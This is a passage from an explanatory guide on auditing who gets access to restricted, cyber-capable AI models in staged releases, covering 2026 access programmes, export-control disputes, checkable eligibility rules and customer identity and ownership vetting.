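# Auditing Eligibility Enforcement in Staged Releases of AI Models

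## Staged release and the claim an audit has to test

A staged release makes an AI model available to a restricted group of users first, and may open it to wider groups weeks or months later, or not at all. The developer writes an eligibility rule stating the condition a customer or person must meet to get the model, checks applicants against it, and gives access to those who pass. An audit of eligibility enforcement examines what the developer did to determine whether the people who used the model were eligible under the rule.

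OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps during 2019, smallest version first, because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. Staged release returned in 2026 as a way of selling the most capable models, and the worry is now mostly about hacking.

Attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to fix them or to break in. The developer can't tell which from the wording of the request, so it looks at who is asking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to be as capable before long, so it wanted defenders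 to have that capability first.

Companies can also make money from staged releases. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described "selective access" as a way to control the most cyber-capable models while still commercialising them, and pointed out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI moved first, starting a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. A trusted access programme gives verified customers a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public does not get. In April the company added tiers, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that users who passed the most demanding verification would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. On 7 May OpenAI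 released a limited preview of a successor, which it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Anthropic started with a narrower release. Project Glasswing opened on 7 April with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic did not plan to make that model generally available. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 organisations and announced the addition of about 150 more. In June, a US export order also interrupted access to the next version, Mythos 5.

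In August OpenAI reorganised its programme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers: Daybreak Blue, which loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of "alpha testers" would get its advanced cyber functions first, Daybreak Blue customers would get them later, and everyone else would get a more guarded Astra. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reported that this rollout began on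 3 September, with a limited set of organisations getting access before paying users, and that the broad version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

Google's version is the Fairwind Program, which is open to selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google restricted its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon only briefly. It announced Argon on 30 September for selected security partners, whom it barred from reselling or sharing their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. About two weeks later, any paying API user could access it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

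The other two developers have kept adjusting their tiers. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three and began moving Glasswing members into the most restricted one. On 5 November OpenAI announced another security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and even Daybreak Red customers need separate approval to use it. The table shows the arrangements in place around the start of December 2026.

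| Tier | Who may have it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, with no default cap on users | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | The same models for authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users, after a review in collaboration with the US government | The same models for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
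| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, enterprises and governments | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Google: Fairwind | Organisations that pass background checks, for their internal security teams | Gemini models for cyber work |

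### What an eligibility audit examines

Eligibility rules set who may use a model, while safeguards limit what it will do for them. People confuse the two because developers now sell them together. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 generally and keeps Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. The company states in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that both are the same underlying model. The customer's status determines which safeguards apply.

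Eligibility enforcement and safeguards can fail separately. If someone borrows a colleague's Daybreak Red login and asks only harmless questions, the safeguards have nothing to stop, but the eligibility rule is still broken. An approved penetration tester who talks the model into helping with extortion has broken the usage policy and perhaps bypassed a safeguard, but he was eligible to use the model. An eligibility audit should catch the borrowed login and leave the extortion to misuse monitoring.

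Safeguards affect how much harm an eligibility failure can do. OpenAI tested its models internally on advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. By OpenAI's own measure, then, a Blue account gives an ineligible user very little beyond what any paying user could get. A Red account would let that user get nearly all of these requests completed, so an auditor with limited hours should spend most of them on Red.

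Those percentages come from a model evaluation, in which an evaluator gives a model tasks under test conditions and scores the answers. OpenAI's evaluation found that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. That is a good reason to restrict Astra, but it doesn't show who holds an account. An auditor starts from a stated criterion, here the eligibility rule, and collects evidence of whether an organisation kept to it. The evidence is customer files, account settings, logs and the results of attempts to gain access.

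Auditors also distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would do its job when people followed it, and it operated effectively if it did its job throughout the audit period. A Type I SOC 2 report, a standard auditor's report on a service company's controls, covers their design on a given date, while a Type II report covers their operation over a span of months. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists a current Type II report among the documents that an in-house red team can offer as proof of its employer's security programme.

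The terms that developers publish for their own programmes describe design, and some of that design is good. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that after OpenAI approves an organisation for Daybreak, nobody there has access until an administrator switches it on, which the administrator is supposed to do only for approved groups or projects. The guide can't show how these controls operate in practice, including whether an administrator gave access to the whole engineering department.

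Anthropic's cap of 75 users is another case. If an organisation using the Claude Console exceeds the cap, all its workspaces are supposed to lose access until the number of users comes down. An auditor can test the design by reading the configuration and perhaps adding a 76th user to a dummy account. Testing the operation requires finding the days on which real customers exceeded the cap and checking that their access stopped.

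### The claim and its five premises

What a developer would like to be able to say after a restricted launch is this:

> During period T, model M at tier K was used only by people who met rule R.

Each letter must be defined before testing begins. The period matters because the rules can change during it. OpenAI required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September 2026, so an audit of August to October has to apply two versions of R. The model matters because one set of weights can be sold under two names. The tier label can also be ambiguous. According to OpenAI's Daybreak help page, a Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if the user's organisation also has Red approval, and standard safeguards otherwise. Two users with the same tier label can therefore get quite different responses from the model, so K has to include both the user's tier and the organisation's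 approval.

The claim that no ineligible person used the model is narrower than the claim that none could have used it. If an ineligible person holds a working account for three months but never sends a request, the first claim remains true. The auditor should still report the account, because the control failed and the claim is true only by luck.

Because the claim contains the word "only", a single ineligible use refutes it. The claim does not cover defenders whom a rule wrongly keeps out, so a developer that admitted nobody would satisfy it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work.

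The claim rests on five premises:

1. The rule can be tested: two competent people with the same facts would agree on whether someone met it.
2. Every customer the developer admitted met the rule.
3. Every recorded use came from an authorised user, meaning a person whom both the rule and the approved customer permit to use the model.
4. The records include every use, and nobody has altered them.
5. Someone independent of the developer tested all of this.

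If the admitted customers met the rule, and every recorded use came from one of their authorised users, then every recorded use was eligible. If the records are also complete, then every use was eligible, which is the claim the audit has to test. A testable rule gives "eligible" a fixed meaning. Unlike the other premises, independence isn't needed for the claim to be true, but without an independent check, outsiders have only the developer's word.

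Doubts add up along this chain. If an auditor is 95% sure of the vetting, 95% sure that the recorded uses came from authorised users and 95% sure of the records, and the three 5% chances of error don't overlap, the auditor can be only 85% sure that all three hold. To be at least 95% sure of all three however the chances of error overlap, the auditor would need to be a little over 98% sure of each.

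A hypothetical launch makes it easier to estimate the size of the failures. In this example, 210 organisations apply for a restricted model, and 10 of them are ineligible. The developer admits about 200, which have 20,000 users in total. During the 90-day restricted stage, users send 50 million requests, some through the developer's own interface and some through one cloud platform. The number of organisations is close to Glasswing's after its June expansion, but the other figures are invented. On average, each organisation has 100 users and sends 250,000 requests, and each user sends 2,500, or about 28 a day.

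An audit cannot test a rule that is too vague for reviewers to apply consistently. For example, one factor OpenAI weighs for Daybreak is the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. Of two reviewers reading the same 210 files, one could find 10 ineligible applicants and the other 25, even if the factor is a sensible one to consider. The developer can then report full compliance on its own reading, and nobody could contradict it. Unwritten exceptions cause a similar problem. OpenAI offers Daybreak Red only to organisations, but it acknowledges that some individuals may have it as an exception. An auditor would need to see the terms of those exceptions.

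Now suppose the rule is clear but the vetting misses one of the 10 ineligible applicants, so the developer admits 201 organisations. At the average rate, the ineligible one brings in 100 users and 250,000 requests, about 0.5% of all traffic. Those users all log in correctly through an approved account. If later checks only compare users with the list of admitted customers, all 100 will pass, because their organisation is wrongly on that list.

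Even if a developer vets every customer correctly, people other than a customer's authorised users may still gain access to the model. This is called onward access, and unauthorised people did get into Mythos Preview in April 2026. Onward access is hard to detect because a contractor using an employee's key looks the same as the employee in the developer's access log. A program may also hold the key, in which case the auditor has to find the person who runs it. Customers hold much of the evidence. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for example, requires partner organisations to track their own employees' access and use. In the invented launch, that would mean 200 separate sets of staff records, which the developer did not make and may never have seen.

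Even a small fraction of missing records can represent a lot of use. A log that captures 99.9% of 50 million requests lacks 50,000, as many as 20 average users would send over the full 90 days. If the gaps are scattered at random, most of the affected users would still appear elsewhere in the log. But the gaps may not be random. If the cloud platform failed to pass on one customer's records, the developer's log could look nearly complete while missing a whole organisation. Deliberate alteration is even harder to deal with, because whoever deletes an entry will choose one that matters to the audit.

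The last requirement is independence. The developer in the invented launch wrote the rule, picked the customers and keeps the logs, and it earns money from every organisation it lets in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI treats defensive security sales as a critical revenue stream and declined to name the organisations among Astra's alpha testers. OpenAI may have good reasons, since a published list would tell attackers whom to target. But nobody outside the company can check any tester against the rule without the list, so the developer has to share it in confidence with someone it does not control.

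## Writing an eligibility rule that can be checked

An eligibility rule can depend on who a customer is, what kind of organisation it is, where its people come from or what they want the model for. Before testing a rule, an auditor has to know which fact would prove a breach and whether the developer can observe that fact.

| Kind of rule | Fact that would prove a breach | Can the developer observe it? |
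|---|---|---|
| Named list | An account outside the listed organisations reached the model | Yes, from account records, if the list gives exact legal names |
| Criteria: profession or sector | The customer did not do the required kind of work while it had access | Partly, from documents that the customer supplies |
| Criteria: ownership | An excluded owner held too large a share | Partly, from company registers, though owners can hide behind nominees |
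| Nationality | A user had the wrong citizenship or residence status | Only by checking each user's documents |
| Location | A user was in an excluded place when sending a request | Roughly, from the network address, which a user can disguise |
| Purpose | A user did work that the rule does not allow | Sometimes, from prompts and outputs, if the developer keeps them |

A named list is the easiest eligibility rule to check, since the auditor only compares two sets of names. But a clean result is little evidence that the right customers got in. If "eligible" just means "on the list", adding a name makes that customer eligible, so whoever writes the list cannot make a mistake. In the invented launch, the developer wrongly admitted one of 10 ineligible applicants. Under a list rule, that applicant would count as eligible and the auditor would find no error.

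Criteria include the reason for admission in the rule, so an auditor can disagree with the developer about a particular customer. Reviewers can also disagree with each other, and a developer can measure this before launch by giving two reviewers the same files. Suppose that, for the two reviewers who found 10 and 25 ineligible applicants among 210, the longer list includes everyone on the shorter one. They agree on 195 files, or 93%, but most of those are easy approvals. They agree on only 10 of the 25 applicants that at least one of them would reject. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. A developer that got this result should rewrite the criterion before using it.

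Purpose is the hardest condition to check, because the wording of a request doesn't reliably show it. If a customer asks the model to scan a server, the proof that the server's owner agreed is usually a contract, which the developer doesn't have. If the customer also has zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs, the developer can't review the request later either.

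### The order of 12 June 2026

Nationality looks like a simple condition on paper. In June 2026 Anthropic had to apply one almost immediately and could not.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carried by News Times. Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

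Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is plausible, because an email address, a payment card and a billing country don't establish citizenship, and a business customer's users may be people the developer has never dealt with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for establishing users' nationality.

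Even if Anthropic had held every user's passport, it would still have had to decide what the order's terms meant. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", but Lutnick's term was "foreign person". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export regulations exclude lawful US residents from that term and include organisations incorporated abroad. A French engineer with a green card is a foreign national in everyday speech but not a foreign person under the regulations. An American on a business trip to Toronto isn't a foreign person either, but the order also restricted foreign destinations, and the model's answers would reach her in Canada.

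Nationality was also a rough proxy for the risk that worried the government. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The order cut off Canadian programmers at a legal software company but did not require a licence to serve an American in Ohio who was secretly working for a foreign service.

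In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports more than 100 approved institutions. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

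Under the quoted wording, a US company outside Annex A, with only American staff working in the US, needed no licence. Anthropic nevertheless restored Mythos 5 only to the approved organisations. The government's rule restricted foreign persons and destinations, while Anthropic's excluded everyone who wasn't on the list. The same account could comply with one rule and breach the other, so an auditor checking the last days of June would have had to choose which to apply.

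Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. DW, citing a document seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, but Spencer Fane found no defined criteria for doing so in Lutnick's letter, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

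### Whether access is an export

Lutnick's order treated giving someone access to a model over the internet as exporting it. He used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something. He relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries and on a 2018 power to control emerging technologies. According to an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald, the department had never used the 2018 power before.

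The dispute is mostly about what counts as a "release". Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The question is whether a Canadian who typed a prompt into Fable 5 in California received a release of Fable 5.

The best argument that she did not is that she got only an answer. She never saw the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or its source code. Harvard Law Review points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The regulations also exclude object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, although a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*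 (2026) that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control, and that all three were still on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, and there would be little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

The government's best argument is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If distillation can transfer much of a model's capability abroad, controlling only the weights protects too little. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop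 a controlled item. Since the user receives the answer, nobody would have to argue about whether it was released. But Lutnick's order covered the models rather than their answers, and he did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help to develop.

The case against the order is stronger under the existing text. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but the comparison with object code suggests that the possibility of laborious extraction isn't enough under current law.

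Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for attorneys, sued the US government on 23 June over its order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's advanced models. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that the order had cut off Legion's developers in Canada and that Legion wanted a judge to set it aside. Legion claims that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive told Bloomberg the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

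Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left a judge with little to set aside. The government can argue that the case is moot. Legion can reply that courts sometimes decide a case anyway when the defendant stopped voluntarily and could start again, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. Either way, the withdrawal gave Legion the access it was suing for but didn't settle whether access is an export.

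An auditor needs an answer to the legal question because it determines which event to count. If each reply is an export, a foreign user who sends 2,500 requests may have caused 2,500 breaches, and one who never logs in has caused none. If holding a working account is enough to count as an export, the unused account is a breach too. A developer can avoid this ambiguity in its own rules by stating whether it forbids receiving replies or holding an account.

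### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview and the trusted partners

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models as a limited preview. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. An Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, put the number of customers at roughly 20. OpenAI had not named any of them.

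It isn't clear who chose the partners. The Associated Press described them as approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI called them a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). That wording would be true whether officials picked every name or only received a list.

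CNBC reported in July that the government was going further and, under a new programme called Gold Eagle, would require companies to get its sign-off before bringing partners into a model launch. Quartz (2026) attributes this to one person familiar with the matter, and *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to two. Both summarise CNBC's report, so neither independently confirms it. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and called its work with the companies voluntary. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official told reporters.

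That denial is hard to reconcile with Annex A, although Lutnick had withdrawn the controls by the time the official spoke. It could be accurate for the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, where OpenAI complied with a request and no licence requirement applied. An auditor would have to find out who chose the 20 customers to know whose rule to test. OpenAI should have criteria and files if it made the choice, but it may have only the names if officials did.

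On 4 August the White House met with the largest AI companies about a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the companies agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

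Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework calls for detailed logs of who accesses the models, and that various officials would handle reviews instead of a single office. It was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as partners. So although officials want a good record of who used each model, most of the companies that might apply can't tell who is allowed to use them.

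### Auditing a secret or discretionary rule

Secrecy and discretion cause different problems. A secret rule can still be precise. If a classified rule admits US-owned electricity suppliers with more than 500,000 customers, an auditor with clearance can test it as well as any published rule. But the public has to trust the auditor's report, and suppliers can't tell whether it is worth applying.

An auditor can't test a customer against a discretionary rule, even with full access to the files. Suppose Lutnick had added a company to Annex A without stating a reason, and a rival had complained that the company was unsuitable. No fact about the company could have settled the dispute, because the only condition for being on the list was that Lutnick had put it there.

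Officials have good reasons to want some discretion. They may hold intelligence about a company that they can't put into a criterion, and anyone who knows an exact threshold can arrange to stay just below it. Officials can still write down the judgements they make when they use that discretion.

If officials do that, an auditor can test whether the right person made each decision, before access began and based on a written file. The auditor can also compare similar cases. If two water utilities of the same size applied and only one was approved, the files should contain a difference that explains why. The auditor needs records of refusals as well as approvals to make this comparison, so a list of partners, which contains only approvals, is not enough.

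Without reasons or refusals to examine, the auditor can only check that the developer followed the list. This is still worth doing. The GPT-5.6 Sol preview had only about 20 customers, so an auditor could check them all and would catch any who weren't on the list. The auditor could then report that OpenAI had opened the model only to listed customers. To report that those customers were eligible, the auditor would also need to know why they were chosen.

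### Hard cases

Suppose that Annex A names a US bank, and that a Brazilian analyst works in its New York office on a temporary visa. She needed a licence to use Mythos 5 on 20 June but not on 27 June, because Lutnick's exemption then covered employees of listed entities. Her Brazilian colleague does the same job but works for a staffing agency, so he still needed a licence if the exemption is read literally. Many people would call that result silly, and a reviewer who agreed might let him through. The rule has to state whether contractors count, or two auditors will report different numbers of exceptions at the same bank.

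Now suppose the bank also has staff in London. Some work for a branch, which is legally part of the bank, so they are the bank's employees. Others work for a British subsidiary, which is a separate company and itself a foreign person. If the annex lists only the parent, the branch's staff may use the model but the subsidiary's may not, even if they share a floor. The auditor can't rely on the developer's log to tell the two groups apart, because they may all use the same email domain, and would need the bank's payroll records instead.

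Acquisitions are harder because the facts change during the launch. Suppose that halfway through the hypothetical 90-day stage, a company from an excluded country buys 60% of an approved customer. Under a list rule, the customer stays eligible because its name is still on the list. Under an ownership criterion, it becomes ineligible when the sale closes, and about 125,000 of its 250,000 requests come from an ineligible organisation. The requests look the same before and after the sale, so a developer should require customers to report a change of ownership and should specify whether eligibility ends when the parties sign the deal or when they complete it.

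Sanctions law offers a model for the ownership threshold. Under the 50% rule of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), sanctions also apply to any company in which sanctioned persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. In September 2025 Anthropic announced a similar restriction across its services. It refuses to serve organisations controlled through their ownership from places where it does not sell, such as China, including any company more than 50% owned by businesses headquartered in those places.

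The exact ownership threshold matters for joint ventures, where two partners often hold equal shares. OFAC's "50% or more" rule covers a venture half owned by a sanctioned partner, but Anthropic's numerical test of "more than 50%" doesn't cover one half owned by a Chinese company, so a reviewer has to judge whether that company has control.

An eligibility rule also needs a method for counting ownership through a chain of companies. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of an applicant. One reviewer might multiply the two stakes, get 36% and admit the applicant. OFAC treats a company as sanctioned once sanctioned owners hold half of it, and then counts that company's whole stake in the next one. A reviewer using that method would count 60% and refuse the applicant. Anthropic's announcement covered indirect ownership but did not give a method,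 so both reviewers could claim to have followed it.

No numerical threshold will catch every worrying connection. A company can depend heavily on Chinese suppliers or customers without having any Chinese shareholders. Semafor reported US concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China; the concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications provider. But two reviewers could not apply "too closely linked" consistently. A developer that shares this worry can keep the numerical threshold and also record a decision on each company that passes it but still causes concern.

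In the last case, an approved firm misuses the model. Suppose the listed bank's security team uses Mythos 5 to probe a supplier's network without permission. The team is eligible, as was the penetration tester who turned to extortion, because the exemption of 26 June depended only on who employed them. If the developer makes purpose a condition of access, the same probe would be an eligibility breach.

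A developer that wants to include purpose in the rule can tie it to a document that names a team, gives a project number or lists the systems the customer owns. People have much less room to argue about whether a scanned address was on such a list than about whether the scan was "defensive".

### What to put in writing

A short rule can settle most of these cases in advance. Here is an invented one:

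> This is version 3, in force from 00:00 UTC on 10 March 2027. Employees of an organisation in Annex A may use model M on systems listed in that organisation's application. An organisation includes any company in which it directly holds more than 50% of the voting shares. Contractors are not employees. Holding a working account without meeting these conditions is a breach, even if the holder never uses it. The head of trusted access alone decides on additions, removals and exemptions.

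The developer needs to keep every version of the text and the annex, with the time each took effect. The rule on Mythos 5 changed three times in June 2026 alone. Overwriting an old annex would destroy the only standard for judging logins made while it was in effect.

Naming the decision-maker gives the auditor someone to question and a signature to look for. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick who in the administration would decide whether Anthropic could restore access, and on what criteria. An auditor might have to ask the same questions under the August framework, in which various officials take part.

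Exemptions need a written record too, with the customer's name, the reason, the approver and an end date. Without that record, an auditor who finds an individual on OpenAI's Daybreak Red, a tier for organisations, can't tell whether the account is a permitted exemption or a mistake. The developer should write the record before access begins, because once the auditor asks, the developer could come up with a reason for any account.

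## Vetting customers before and after admission

A developer with a written eligibility rule still has to find out which applicants meet it. Banks have long done similar work, called "know your customer" (KYC). Before opening an account, they establish who the customer is, who owns it and what the account is for. Vetting for a restricted model follows much the same order. The developer identifies the person applying, then the organisation and its owners, and checks their names against sanctions lists. It then looks at the work they do, gets a signature and makes a decision, which it should revisit later.

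### Proving who a person is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard for checking identities, SP 800-63. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), divides the check into three tasks: working out which real person the applicant claims to be, confirming that the documents are genuine, and confirming that they belong to the applicant. It sets three identity assurance levels (IALs) for how thorough the check should be.

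| Level | Evidence | How the checker links it to the applicant | What it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document | For example, a code sent to a phone number tied to the document; a face match is optional | Automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | One "superior" document, two "strong" ones, or one "strong" and one "fair" | A face match, a code posted to a confirmed address, or a login to a linked account | Basic forgery, stolen documents, targeted deception |
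| IAL3 | At least what IAL2 requires | A trained agent deals directly with the applicant on site and collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint | Advanced forgery and deception |

Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, a document counts as "superior" at IAL2 only if the checker verifies its digital signature, for instance by reading a passport's chip. If the checker only photographs the passport, it counts as "strong" at best.

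Anthropic asks for one physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Applicants can't use photocopies or a driver's licence stored on a phone. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also uses Persona, and combines a government ID with know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

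Neither company states which IAL its check reaches. One photographed document and a selfie would fall short of IAL2, unless Persona also reads the passport's chip or gathers a second piece of evidence that Anthropic doesn't mention. Even IAL2 is low if the main worry is a foreign intelligence service, which can produce more than basic forgeries. A developer could reasonably arrange IAL3 sessions for one administrator at each of 200 organisations, but not for 20,000 users.

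A passed check proves that a particular living person is applying, but not that she still works for the company she names or that she isn't applying on behalf of someone who would fail. NIST treats what a person is entitled to as outside its guidelines. The check also covers few of the people who will end up using the model. Under Anthropic's programme, an approved organisation's administrator can add colleagues without a new application. In the invented launch, checking one administrator per organisation would leave about 19,800 people admitted without a check, on their employer's word.

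### Finding the organisation and its owners

Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number. At OpenAI, Persona emails the contact named on the application to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then runs what it calls "internal eligibility and suitability checks".

A registration number proves that a company exists, but anyone can usually look one up. A fraudster could copy a hospital's number, buy a web domain one letter away from the hospital's and apply in its name. Anthropic tells organisations to apply from their own email domain if they have one. That helps only if a reviewer confirms the domain independently, or phones the hospital on a number that doesn't come from the application.

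To find an applicant's owners, a reviewer looks up its shareholders and repeats the search for any shareholder that is a company. The search ends at people, a government or a listed company. A reviewer who stopped at the first shareholder would have seen only a Singaporean owner in the earlier example, where a Chinese company owned the applicant through Singapore. Even a full search finds only the declared owners, who may be nominees.

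Sanctions screening compares the names of the applicant, the company, its owners and its directors with official lists. A clean result shows that none of those names matched on that day. Names from Arabic, Russian or Chinese can have several English spellings, so screening software also reports near matches, and a person has to rule out the false ones. If the 210 applicants gave five names each and 2% matched by coincidence, a reviewer would have 21 false matches to investigate. A stricter match setting would save work but miss more real matches. The reviewer needs to finish the ownership search before screening, because OFAC's 50% rule covers companies that aren't on any list.

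The published requirements for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program include no ownership or sanctions screening, and OpenAI doesn't specify what its internal checks cover. Both companies may well do this screening anyway, since US sanctions law binds them. But an outsider can't tell which sanctions lists they use or how far up a chain of owners they look.

### Checking the work and getting a signature

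For Red Team Access, Anthropic publishes detailed lists of acceptable evidence. A penetration testing firm can offer a single item in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
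- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

This evidence shows that a firm has done security work. A criminal group could collect it too, by registering a company, waiting a year and hiring two certified testers who don't know its plans. But that would take time and money and leave records, so the requirements are worth having.

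An applicant's future conduct is harder to establish. OpenAI may ask which defensive work the applicant wants to support, and on its enterprise form, *Request Daybreak Access*, it asks whether the request is for a government entity. The answers are the applicant's own statements and don't prove what the applicant will do.

Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It considers the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or legally compel a customer to give up access. These concerns are sensible, but Anthropic doesn't publish how it weighs them.

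The applicant then signs an attestation, a formal statement that certain things are true. Red Team applicants attest that they use phishing-resistant login and devices the organisation controls, and that they have background checks in place, among other controls. The signature proves that a named person made the promise, which gives the developer grounds to remove a customer that broke it, but it doesn't prove that the controls exist. Anthropic can see how old an API key is, but an auditor would have to ask the customer for records to confirm that it ran background checks.

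### The decision and later re-checks

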